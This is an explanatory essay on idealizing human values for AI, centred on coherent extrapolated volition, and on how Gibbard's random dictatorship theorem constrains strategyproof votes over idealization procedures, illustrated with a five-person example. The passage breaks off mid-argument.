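# Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem and asking people how an AI should idealize their values

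## Idealization procedures and the problem of choosing one

Idealizing a person's values means working out what that person would value under better conditions, such as having the facts right, after years of reflection, or after long argument with other people. Philosophers have used the idea in theories of what is good for someone. It also has a practical use in artificial intelligence (AI), because the builders of a very capable system could direct it to serve people's idealized values instead of their present ones. An idealization procedure is a specified way of getting from the present values to the idealized ones. Different procedures can lead to different values, so somebody has to choose one. The builders could do it themselves, or they could ask people to vote. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if no voter can ever gain by ranking the options dishonestly, the voting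 rule, even one that uses chance, must be a mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ranking or can select only from two fixed options.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for an AI that follows idealized values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense Fred's volition.

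A later wiki article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a more everyday example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, assuming the person would want it if they knew what was inside. Extrapolating someone's volition means doing this deliberately, by taking a model of their mind, changing something in it, and working out what the changed mind would want.

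In the lemonade example, extrapolation adds one fact about a refrigerator. It can also add arguments the person has not considered, or knowledge of themselves. In one of Arbital's examples, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. In another, a person campaigns against green shoes and believes they do so out of pure goodness. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and might stop campaigning.

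CEV extends this to all of humankind. The AI would do what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and "had grown up farther together". "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might object to being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. On Arbital's account, the AI should then prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the pizza. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as on how many people share them. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one in 60%. In a later variant, representatives of different views bargain in a kind of parliament.

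Several recent papers doubt that idealization has a single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to anything coherent. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to treating an idealized state as a truer version of human values and present disagreement as noise to filter out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique, static target. These are philosophical positions, not findings, since nobody has yet extrapolated a person's values. If they are even partly right, a designer cannot rank procedures by how close each comes to the correct answer, and the choice of procedure partly determines what the answer will be.

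### Three procedures that can disagree

Suppose the candidates are these:

- **S, solitary reflection.** The AI works out what each person would value after many years of thinking alone, with any facts they ask for.
- **G, group deliberation.** The same, except that the person spends those years in discussion with others.
- **F, factual correction.** The AI replaces each person's false beliefs about matters of fact with true ones and changes nothing else.

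Suppose also that the AI applies the chosen procedure to everybody and then combines the results in a way its designers fixed beforehand. The outcome of a procedure is what the AI would end up doing if the designers used that procedure.

If the Capulets really did kill the brother of the man who wants revenge on them, he has made no factual error, so F leaves his wish unchanged. Under S he has years to think about where feuds lead, and he may let the matter go or remain set on revenge. Under G he has to hear from the Capulets and from neighbours who are tired of the fighting. An AI acting for him would do quite different things in these cases, and each time it could claim to serve the values he would hold under better conditions.

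Yudkowsky says that CEV should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making their decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably live among other people, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them nicer. That counts against S. A defender of S could answer that groups also produce conformity and bullying, and that a person who gives way after ten years of pressure has not obviously learned anything. F is attractive because it stays close to the person's present self. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to that present self. He thinks that one human helping another should stop where the other would readily agree, because people extrapolate each other badly and like to meddle. But he does not apply the same limit to an AI, and he doubts that facts are enough. In his example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer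 who has never heard of AI. To say how a powerful AI should behave, Fred would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask.

Experiments help only a little here, since the closest ones are short and deal with opinions on single policies. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy, Esterling and colleagues (2025) recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to an online discussion, to deliberation on their own, or to a control group that received only information. These conditions are close to G, S and F. Public discussion brought more benefits on several measures, but such benefits don't necessarily mean that people's values changed. In *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change*, Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025) note that little is known about how information,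 private reflection and online discussion each affect opinions, and they designed an experiment to measure these effects separately.

Citizens' juries, in which a small group of lay people hears evidence and then deliberates, show that information and discussion together can change people's views substantially. In *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, all the male jurors favoured the screening test before the meeting and 12% did afterwards. Some of that fall may have occurred because the organizers changed the question by telling jurors to take the point of view of the common interest. According to *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, several jurors in New Zealand changed their views, but the group ended up polarized. Because both juries combined facts with discussion, their results cannot separate the effect F would have from the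 effect G would have.

Discussion may also change who agrees with whom. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online deliberative polls, one with 6,342 people and one with 1,529, spanning 32 countries. The order of people's opinions, from one side of an issue to the other, changed more among those who deliberated than among controls who only answered the survey. For a proposal like CEV, under which the AI acts only where extrapolated wishes agree, this is a reason to expect G and S to leave the AI with different areas of agreement to act on.

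### Why designers might ask, and why people might not answer honestly

Yudkowsky holds that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He concedes that they unavoidably have a large influence, because they choose the starting procedure, and different starting procedures may settle into different final ones. He would tolerate about three tries, but he would call it gerrymandering if a programmer searched the acceptable procedures for one that suited that programmer especially well.

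Idealized people cannot choose the procedure that first idealizes them. Somebody must specify how to produce wiser versions of people without relying on those versions' idea of wisdom. Yudkowsky intended CEV to revise itself once it was running, and perhaps to replace itself entirely, but it would still need an initial procedure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more general point that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people differ over those too. Philosophers who think that morality is the product of a rational procedure also disagree about which procedure.

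So people with unimproved values have to pick the first procedure. Designers who do not want to impose their own choice could hold a consultation in which participants rank a menu of procedures. One objection is that participants would be choosing a remedy for their confusion while still confused. Yudkowsky distrusts direct votes precisely because people's decisions do not match their volitions. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a choice by the programmers, who are also unimproved and far fewer.

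Participants who disagree about values might still agree on a method for improving them. Arbital compares them to two honest scientists, one of whom believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither will accept an AI with the other's number built in, and neither wants a compromise number. But both might accept an AI that reasons well from evidence, since each expects to turn out right. Arbital adds that agreement is easier if the AI has not yet produced an answer or does not reveal it.

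Most of the argument depends on that condition. Two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass both want the true value, whatever it is. But someone who cares about animals or the future of a religion has a stake in what the procedure yields, and will judge it by the result they expect. Yudkowsky himself gives an example, in which unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers are building a powerful AI. He thinks they would advise him to extrapolate everyone to a medium distance, because they expect that by then all humanity would have seen the light of Islam.

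Once people judge procedures by their results, they have a reason to vote strategically. A participant whose favourite has no chance may do better by naming another procedure. At the end of his essay, Yudkowsky says he would enjoy knowing that his own choices counted in the extrapolation, though not in any way he understood well enough to be tempted to manipulate his vote.

### A vote among five people

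In this invented example, five participants rank the procedures S, G and F. The table gives the value each participant places on each procedure, based on the outcome they expect from it.

| Participants | S (solitary) | G (group) | F (facts only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each person's favourite counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0. Participant 1 values G at 0.8, which means they would be equally content with G for certain or a gamble that gives S with probability 0.8 and F with probability 0.2. Each person has their own scale, so the numbers can't be compared between participants.

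Suppose the designers use plurality voting, in which each participant names one procedure, the procedure with the most votes wins, and a coin flip breaks a tie for first place. If all five participants vote honestly, S and F get two votes each and G gets one, so the coin decides between S and F.

The result of this vote is a lottery, meaning an assignment of a probability to each option: one half to S, one half to F, zero to G. To judge a lottery, a participant multiplies the value of each option by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the lottery's expected utility. For participant 5 the honest result is worth

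½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25.

If participant 5 votes for S instead and the others vote as before, S wins outright with three votes, and participant 5 gets 0.5 for certain. Misreporting doubles participant 5's expected utility. Nobody else can gain by misreporting. For instance, if participant 1 switches from S to G, F and G tie, and participant 1's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Participant 5 would be tempted to lie even if S were not worth exactly 0.5 to them, because S for certain beats an even chance of S or F as long as they like S at all better than F. But whether lying helps also depends on the other ballots. Suppose participant 2 were going to vote for G. An honest vote from participant 5 would then create a tie between G and F, for an expected utility of 0.5, whereas a vote for S would create a tie between S and F, for an expected utility of 0.25. Lying gains 0.25 in the original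 case and loses 0.25 in this one, so if these are the only two possibilities, participant 5 should lie only if the original case seems more likely. A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can ever raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the other ballots are. Plurality is not strategyproof, because participant 5 gains by lying in the original case.

Designers who took the manipulated ballots at face value would see three votes for S and none for G, and might conclude that most participants think solitary reflection is the best way to improve human values, when only two do. Participants 3 and 4 would get the procedure they like least. Three of the five participants prefer G to S, and three prefer G to F, yet G received no votes. All five would also have preferred G for certain to the coin toss that honest voting gave them, because G is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5 to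 each of the first four, and 1 instead of 0.25 to participant 5.

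## What Gibbard proved about voting with chance

Plurality voting let participant 5 gain by naming S instead of G. Designers who want honest ballots have almost no hope of finding a better rule among those that don't use chance, such as rules that award points for second places or eliminate the weakest procedure in rounds. Gibbard (1973) proved this first, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Demuynck (2026) notes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

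The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that take ranked ballots and select a single option without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these three features:

- Somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.
- One fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible results.
- No more than two results are possible.

So if S, G and F can each win, and no single person always decides the result, there is some set of ballots where a participant does better by lying.

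This theorem doesn't cover plurality with a coin toss for ties, because the result can be a lottery. Gibbard had already argued in 1973 that nobody can say whether a rule with ties is open to manipulation until they know how the ties are broken. If a coin breaks them, the designers need a theorem about lotteries. They might also hope that a small random element would make lying too risky to be worthwhile.

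### Decision schemes

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls the rules he studies decision schemes. A decision scheme takes everyone's ranking of a finite list of options and assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The ballots contain no utilities or ties, and the main theorem would fail if ties were allowed. Plurality with a coin toss is a decision scheme that uses only the top line of each ballot. A rule without chance is a decision scheme that always gives probability 1 to a single option.

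A person's ranking of options does not determine which lotteries they prefer. Participant 1 ranks S above G above F and values them at 1, 0.8 and 0, so they prefer G to a coin toss between S and F. Someone with the same ranking might value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and would prefer the coin toss to G. Gibbard says a utility scale fits a ranking if it gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options, as both of these do.

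A decision scheme is manipulable if, for some set of ballots from the other voters, a voter can get a lottery with higher expected utility by submitting a false ranking instead of an honest one. The gain only has to occur on one utility scale that fits the voter's honest ranking. A scheme that is not manipulable is strategyproof.

This standard is demanding because one conceivable utility scale is enough to make a scheme manipulable, even if no participant has that scale. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) uses an equivalent test that does not mention utilities. An honest ballot must give the voter at least as good a chance of getting their favourite as any false ballot would, at least as good a chance of getting one of their top two, and so on down the ranking. Plurality fails this test at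 the top two, because participant 5's chance of getting G or S is one half with an honest ballot and 1 with a false one.

### Three schemes that reward honesty

Strategyproof decision schemes do exist. Gibbard gives three, and calls them unattractive.

- **Random ballot.** Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt its first choice.
- **Random pair vote.** Collect the ballots, draw two options from a hat, and use the ballots to decide between those two by majority.
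- **Coin flip.** Toss a coin, and use the random ballot if it lands heads and the random pair vote if it lands tails.

The economist Richard Zeckhauser had described the random ballot four years earlier, in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (1973). He called it the "random dictator system" and used a revolving drum instead of the hat.

Under the random ballot, a participant's vote matters only if it is drawn, and then they get whatever they ranked first, so they have no reason to put anything but their favourite there. Under the random pair vote, a lie can change the result only if the two options drawn are ones the liar has put in the wrong order and the liar's vote decides the majority. The liar then gets the option they like less. With the coin flip, lying can't help whichever way the coin lands.

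In the five-person example, participants 1 and 2 rank the procedures S, G, F. Participants 3 and 4 rank them F, G, S, and participant 5 ranks them G, S, F. The random ballot therefore picks S with probability 2/5, F with probability 2/5 and G with probability 1/5. The random pair vote chooses each pair with probability 1/3. G beats both S and F by three votes to two, and S beats F by the same margin, so G wins with probability 2/3, S wins with probability 1/3, and F never wins. The coin flip between the two methods gives each procedure the average of its two probabilities.

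| Rule, with honest ballots | S | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random ballot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Random pair vote | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 11/30 ≈ 0.37 | 13/30 ≈ 0.43 | 0.2 |

Zeckhauser had extended the random ballot by giving each voter several tickets in the drum, most for their first choice, fewer for their second and fewer still for their third. He concluded that only variants of the random dictator system would lead people to rank the options honestly. Gibbard points out in a footnote that the random pair vote is a counterexample, if by "variants" Zeckhauser meant these ticket systems. With tickets, what each person's ballot adds to an option's chances doesn't depend on how everyone else votes, but in the random pair vote, participant 5's preference for G over S matters only because the other four split two against two.

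### The theorem

The definitions needed for the theorem are these:

- A scheme is **unilateral** if there is one fixed person such that the resulting lottery stays the same whenever that person's ballot stays the same.
- A scheme is **duple** if there are two fixed options such that every other option has probability zero, whatever the ballots.
- A scheme is a **probability mixture** of other schemes if it gives each option a weighted average of the probabilities they give it. The weights are positive, add up to one and do not depend on the ballots.

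Because the weights are fixed, the organizers could run a mixture by picking one of its component schemes at random before anyone opens a ballot. The random ballot is a mixture of five unilateral schemes, one for each participant, each with weight 1/5. The random pair vote is a mixture of three duple schemes, each with weight 1/3.

Gibbard first states a weak version of his theorem: *any strategyproof decision scheme can be written as a probability mixture whose components are all unilateral or duple.*

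The converse is false. A rule that always adopts participant 1's last choice is unilateral, but participant 1 should obviously turn their ballot upside down. A rule that considers only S and F, and adopts the one with fewer supporters, is duple and just as bad. Gibbard's full theorem excludes such cases by adding two conditions: *the strategyproof decision schemes are exactly the probability mixtures whose components are all localized and nonperverse, and are each unilateral or duple.*

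Both conditions are easiest to understand in terms of a swap, in which one person exchanges two neighbouring options on their ballot and changes nothing else. A scheme is localized if a swap leaves the probability of every other option unchanged, so probability can move only between the two swapped options. (Gibbard's official definition uses blocks of options. If a voter reorders their top two options, or the options below them, the total probability of the top two must stay the same, and the same must hold for a top block of any size. He proves that the two definitions are equivalent.) A scheme is nonperverse if moving an option up by one swap never lowers its probability.

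Suppose participant 5 changes their ballot from G, S, F to S, G, F while the others vote as before. The probabilities change as follows.

| Rule | Change in S | Change in G | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Random pair vote | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Plurality | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the random ballot and the random pair vote, participant 5's swap moves probability from their favorite procedure to their second choice. Under plurality, the swap takes half the total probability away from F, even though F was not one of the two procedures swapped. Plurality is therefore not localized, which is why participant 5 gained by lying.

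The theorem rules out a kind of scheme that Gibbard thinks people might have hoped for, one that uses the ballots to find the best option in some sensible way and uses chance only to break ties for best. In a strategyproof scheme, chance must first select a person or a pair of options without regard to how anyone voted. The ballots then matter only within that selection.

### Why honesty forbids side effects

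The proof begins by showing that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it is localized and nonperverse.

Suppose a scheme is not localized. Then there is a voter who, by rearranging options within their top block or below it, can raise the total probability of that block by some amount ε. Gibbard constructs a voter who would want to do this. Let the voter value every option in the block at between 1 and 1 + ε, and every option outside it at between 0 and ε. Such a voter cares a great deal about getting something from the block and very little about which option it is. If honesty gives the block total probability q, the honest lottery is worth less than

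(1 + ε) × q + ε × (1 − q) = q + ε.

The dishonest lottery gives the block probability q + ε, and everything in the block is worth at least 1, so the lottery is worth at least q + ε. The voter gains by lying, so the scheme is manipulable.

Zeckhauser had made a similar argument for ballots that name only a first choice. Suppose two voters both rank A first, B second and C third, and switching a vote from A to B would make C less likely to win. A voter who only slightly prefers A to B but detests C would vote for B. A voter who much prefers A to B and thinks B hardly better than C would vote for A. Because voters with the same ranking would cast different ballots, a rule meant to bring out honest rankings cannot let the switch affect C's chances.

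Now suppose that a scheme is localized but perverse. Then some voter who ranks x just above y could lower y's probability by swapping the two. Because the scheme is localized, x's probability would rise by the same amount, so the voter would benefit from lying.

A scheme with both properties is strategyproof. A voter can turn an honest ranking into any false one by a series of swaps, each of which lifts an option over one that the voter truly prefers. For instance, participant 1 can go from S, G, F to F, G, S by lifting F over G, then F over S, then G over S. Each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from a procedure participant 1 likes more to one they like less. So the series can't raise participant 1's expected utility on any scale that fits their ranking.

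### How a scheme splits into persons and pairs

The rest of the proof decomposes an arbitrary strategyproof scheme using the effect of a swap, which is how much probability shifts when one person switches two adjacent options in their ranking.

Suppose participant 5 is about to lift S over G, and participant 1 might first swap G and F. Participant 1's swap does not involve S, so it leaves the probability of S unchanged, whether it comes before or after participant 5's swap. S therefore gains the same amount from participant 5's swap whether or not participant 1 swaps first. This argument works for any swap by another person except one between S and G, because every other pair leaves out at least one of the two. So the effect of participant 5's swap can depend only on participant 5's own ranking and on which of S and G each other person ranks higher.

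**Separating the two influences.** Gibbard next shows that these influences simply add up. For a person k swapping options x and y, there are two functions, which he writes γ and δ, such that

effect = γ(how everyone orders x against y) + δ(k's own ranking).

To see why, compare two sets of ballots that differ only in how the other people order S against G. Nothing else about the others' ballots affects the swap, so assume that they all put S and G below F. Participant 5 can now lift S over G by a detour:

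1. Lower S to the bottom, giving G, F, S.
2. Lower G to just above it, giving F, G, S.
3. Swap the two, giving F, S, G.
4. Raise S to the top, giving S, F, G.
5. Raise G to second place, giving S, G, F.

When S passes F, the effect on S's probability depends on how the others order S and F. They all put F higher in both sets of ballots, so the effect is the same in both. When G passes F, S's probability does not change. Only the swap at the bottom can affect S differently in the two sets. So the others' opinions about S and G make the same difference to the effect on S wherever participant 5 ranks the pair, which is what it means for the two influences to add up.

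To split off person k's part of the scheme, Gibbard asks how much probability each option x would lose if k moved it to the bottom of their ballot. The loss may depend on how the others vote, so he takes the smallest possible loss. This is the influence k has over x however the others vote, and these amounts together form k's unilateral component. Within this component, swapping x and y on k's ballot has the smallest effect it could have in the full scheme, which is the minimum of γ plus k's own δ.

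Gibbard subtracts every person's component from the scheme. He also subtracts a constant part, made up of whatever probability each option has even when everyone ranks it last. In what remains, the effect of k's swap is

(γ + δ) − (minimum of γ + δ) = γ − minimum of γ.

The δ cancels, so the effect of swapping x and y in the remainder depends only on how people rank x against y.

**Breaking the remainder into pairs.** When x is at the bottom of every ballot, the remainder gives x nothing, because the constant part has already been removed. Suppose x then rises, one swap at a time, to its actual place on each ballot. Whenever x passes another option w, it gains an amount that depends only on how people order x against w. The total gained against w is the probability that x receives from a scheme confined to x and w. The schemes for all the pairs add up to the whole remainder, and each is duple.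 Gibbard checks that all the parts are localized and nonperverse, then rescales each so that its probabilities add up to one. The original scheme is a mixture of these parts.

Applied to the coin flip in the five-person example, this method recovers the ingredients. If participant 5 moves G from first place to last, G is certain to lose 0.1, which is half of the one-fifth chance that the random ballot gives to participant 5's favourite. It might lose nothing through the random pair vote, since the others might all rank G first and carry it without participant 5's help. Participant 5's own component is therefore 0.1 for G and nothing for S or F. There is no constant part here. The whole lottery breaks up like this:

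| Component | S | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Participants 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Participant 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pair S and G | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Pair G and F | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Pair S and F | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11/30 | 13/30 | 0.2 |

### The step from honesty to random dictatorship

A random dictatorship, which picks a person with fixed probabilities and adopts their first choice, is only one kind of mixture that the theorem allows, and nothing so far forces the designers to use it. The random pair vote is also strategyproof, and it lets no single person decide. Another option is to draw a ballot and adopt its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3. The designers could even ignore the ballots and pick a procedure by lot, which would give nobody a reason to lie.

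Ex post Pareto excludes the others. It requires that an option have probability zero whenever everyone ranks some other option above it. The random pair vote violates this requirement. If all five participants ranked the procedures G, S, F, the pair drawn from the hat would still be S and F one time in three, and S would then win although everyone preferred G.

Gibbard's first corollary, which he credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, is that *if a strategyproof decision scheme has at least three options and satisfies ex post Pareto, it is a probability mixture of dictatorial schemes.* A scheme is dictatorial if one fixed person always gets their first choice.

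The proof uses the main theorem, which implies that the scheme is a mixture of unilateral and duple parts. Suppose one part with positive weight is duple and can choose only x or y. Since there are at least three options, everyone could rank a third option, z, above both. Ex post Pareto then requires x and y to have probability zero, but the duple part gives at least one of them positive probability. This is a contradiction, so the mixture has no duple parts.

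Every part is therefore unilateral. Suppose one part depends only on person k's ballot, and k ranks x above y. If everyone else also ranks x above y, ex post Pareto requires the whole scheme to give y zero probability, so this part must do the same. Since this part depends only on k's ballot, it gives y zero probability however the others vote. The same holds for every option except k's first choice, which therefore gets all the probability, making k the dictator of that part.

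Other economists have since proved this corollary in different ways. Duggan (1996) uses geometry in *A Geometric Proof of Gibbard's Random Dictatorship Theorem*. Nandeibam (1998) adapts Gibbard's reasoning from 1973 in *An alternative proof of Gibbard's random dictatorship result*. Tanaka (2003) gives another proof using ex post Pareto in *An alternative direct proof of Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem*.

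The condition about three options is necessary because, with only S and F to choose from, a simple majority vote is strategyproof and satisfies ex post Pareto without a dictator. The corollary also allows unequal weights, so participant 1 could have a 90% chance of deciding. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) identifies the uniform version, in which all weights are equal, as the only one that treats everyone alike. Designers who insist on equal treatment must therefore use this version, which is the random ballot.

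Gibbard's result also holds under a weaker requirement than ex post Pareto. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, state it using unanimity, which applies only when everyone has the same first choice and requires the scheme to select it for certain. The same proof works. A duple part confined to x and y can't select z when everyone puts z first, and a unilateral part must select its person's first choice, since everyone else might have the same first choice. So designers who want honest ballots and would refuse to overrule a unanimous first choice must use a random dictatorship if the menu has three or more procedures.

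They might try to avoid random dictatorship by tolerating a small chance of an option that everyone agrees is worse than another. Brandt and colleagues show that this gains them little. With m options, if a strategyproof scheme never gives such an option a probability above (1 − ε)/m, then at least a share ε of the scheme is a random dictatorship. With three options, a limit of 10% means that at least 70% of the scheme is a random dictatorship. The coin flip meets this bound exactly. It gives an option that everyone ranks below another a probability of at most 1/6, so ε is one half, and the random ballot makes up half of the scheme.

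Another possible way around the theorem is to have the vote produce a shortlist and make the final choice later. Karmokar and colleagues study schemes that assign probabilities to sets of options, where each voter judges a set by how likely they think each member is to survive the final stage. If voters may hold any beliefs about those chances, random dictatorship is again the only scheme that is unanimous and strategyproof. If all voters treat the options on a shortlist as equally likely to survive, designers can also use a scheme that draws two people at random and shortlists both their favourites. Some further schemes become possible when there are exactly three options and at least four voters.

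### The stronger Pareto requirement

Ex post Pareto compares individual options, while ex ante Pareto compares whole lotteries and requires that no other lottery would give everyone higher expected utility. Gibbard's second corollary is that *a strategyproof decision scheme with at least three options is dictatorial if it satisfies ex ante Pareto for all utility scales that fit the ballots.* This means that one fixed person decides every time, rather than a person chosen by lottery.

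Ex ante Pareto implies ex post Pareto, because if a lottery gives some probability to an option that everyone ranks below another, everyone would prefer to move that probability to the better option. So the scheme must be a random dictatorship. Suppose participant 1 has a 0.2 chance of deciding. Let participant 1 value S at 1, G at 0.9 and F at 0, and let everyone else value F at 1, G at 0.9 and S at 0. The scheme gives S probability 0.2 and F probability 0.8, which is worth 0.2 to participant 1 and 0.8 to each of the others. All of them would prefer G for certain, which is worth 0.9 to each. Gibbard shows that such values exist however the chances are divided, as long as more than one person has a chance. A single fixed dictator avoids the problem, because no lottery could be better for someone who already gets their favourite for certain.

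Zeckhauser had found the same weakness with two voters. One values options A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The random ballot gives them an even chance of A or C, worth 0.5 to each, although B is worth 0.9 to both. If both valued B at 0.1 instead, the even chance would be Pareto optimal. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on rankings gives the same result whether or not B is a good compromise.

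He went on to argue that no voting system that relies on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both Pareto optimal ex ante and "nondictatorial". His theorem also covers ballots that are not rankings, but he uses "nondictatorial" in an unusual sense. With two voters, he calls an outcome dictatorial if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last. Ruling out such outcomes is a much stronger demand than ruling out a fixed dictator, so neither his theorem nor Gibbard's follows from the other.

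The 1977 theorem also gives a new proof of the 1973 one, which covers schemes that never use chance. Under such a scheme, every option has probability 0 or 1, and a weighted average of probabilities can equal 0 or 1 only if they are all equal. So the schemes being averaged are all the same scheme, which is either duple or unilateral. If it is unilateral, the person it depends on must get their favourite among the possible results, because the scheme is strategyproof.

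### Gibbard's judgment of the mixtures

Gibbard calls all mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide, and he does not regard his theorem as a recommendation of lotteries. He thinks the theorem has force because these schemes are so defective, and a community can have honest ballots only by accepting one of them.

The judgment is not part of the proof, and others judge the random ballot less harshly. Brandt and colleagues consider it highly fair, since everyone has the same chance of deciding, but say its main drawback is that it leaves no room for compromise. In the five-person example, G is everyone's first or second choice, but the random ballot gives it only a one-in-five chance of winning.

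How much this matters may depend on what the vote decides. Zeckhauser thinks it can be acceptable for a single limited decision to heavily favor one group, because other decisions may go differently. But when a momentous choice settles many things at once, he wants the result to reflect more than one person's preferences. A vote on how an AI should idealize everyone's values is closer to the momentous kind. If the designers draw participant 3's or 4's ballot, the AI will apply F to all five people, including the three who ranked it last.

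## Whether the theorem covers rankings of procedures

Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options, whatever their reasons. People consulted about idealization rank procedures, and most of them care about a procedure only for what the AI would do as a result. Their rankings depend on how much they value each outcome and how likely they think each procedure is to lead to it. If values and predictions could produce only some of the possible rankings, the designers might find a better rule than the theorem allows that still gives participants no reason to misreport their rankings.

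### From predictions to rankings

Suppose a participant puts a value v(o) on each outcome o, and thinks that procedure P would lead to o with probability p(o given P). The procedure's expected utility for that participant is

U(P) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of p(o given P) × v(o).

The participant's ranking of the procedures is the order of these numbers, from highest to lowest. The participant can use the same numbers to judge a lottery over procedures, just as Gibbard's voters judge lotteries over their options.

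Any strict ranking can arise in this way, whatever the participant's values are, so long as they like some outcome better than another. Give their best outcome the value 1 and their worst the value 0. Take any ranking of k procedures, and let the participant believe that the procedure in place r would bring their best outcome with probability (k − r)/(k − 1) and their worst outcome otherwise. Its expected utility is then

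(k − r)/(k − 1) × 1 + (r − 1)/(k − 1) × 0 = (k − r)/(k − 1).

This is 1 for the first-place procedure and falls in equal steps to 0 for the last-place one. With three procedures, the numbers are 1, ½ and 0. The calculation doesn't depend on which procedure has which place, so the same values can support every ranking.

The steps don't have to be equal. A participant who thinks G has a 0.8 probability of bringing the best outcome, and otherwise expects the worst, values G at 0.8. Predictions alone can therefore produce every utility scale from 0 to 1, as well as every ranking. Gibbard's theorem requires the full range of scales too, because a scheme counts as manipulable if lying would help a voter on at least one scale that fits their ranking.

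The theorem can apply even to people who want exactly the same thing. Suppose all five participants want the AI to end the Capulet feud and care about nothing else. Participants 1 and 2 think that S would certainly end it, that G would end it with probability 0.8, and that F would not end it. Participants 3 and 4 think the same with S and F exchanged. Participant 5 thinks that G would certainly end it, that S would end it with probability 0.5, and that F would not end it. These probabilities are the same numbers as the utilities in the original five-person example, so plurality voting again gives participant 5 a reason to vote dishonestly. Participant 5 believes that the feud has a 25% chance of ending if they vote honestly and a 50% chance if they vote for S, so they would be lying for what they believe is everyone's benefit.

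Karmokar and colleagues give a similar example, in which voters judge a shortlist by which option they expect to survive. Two voters both value options a, b and c at 1, 2 and 3, but they disagree about how likely each option is to survive. The first voter puts the chances at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so she values a shortlist of all three at 1.7 and would rather have b alone, which is worth 2. The second thinks all three are equally likely to survive, so he values the same shortlist at 2 and is indifferent between it and b. Not every ranking of shortlists can arise in this model, since a voter's favourite is always a shortlist with one option on it, but that restriction isn't enough to escape random dictatorship.

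Agreement about predictions doesn't solve the problem if people's values differ. *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers* (2025) considers voters who all make the same prediction about how a shortlist will be resolved. With at least three options, and for nearly every such prediction, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are dictatorial. (These rules choose the shortlist without using chance, so there is one fixed dictator instead of a lottery over dictators.)

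A shared prediction can still make some rankings impossible. If everybody expects G to amount to a coin toss between what S would bring and what F would bring, G's expected utility is halfway between the other two, and nobody can rank it first or last. The derivation above assumes that participants may believe anything about any procedure. That assumption roughly fits the situation of designers who fix the voting rule before they know what people believe.

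### When ballots change what a procedure is worth

The argument so far assumes that U(P) is fixed for each participant, whatever anyone writes on a ballot. Economists call this assumption private values. It can fail because other people's ballots are evidence about outcomes, or because the AI uses the ballots when it extrapolates.

The evidence problem comes first, with only S and G on the menu. Everyone wants the feud to end, and exactly one of the two procedures would end it. Before anyone investigates, each is equally likely to be the right one. Each of the five participants then finds a private clue, which independently points to the right procedure with probability 0.6. The rule adopts G if all five vote for it, and S otherwise. With private values this rule is strategyproof, because voting for the procedure a participant likes less can only help that procedure.

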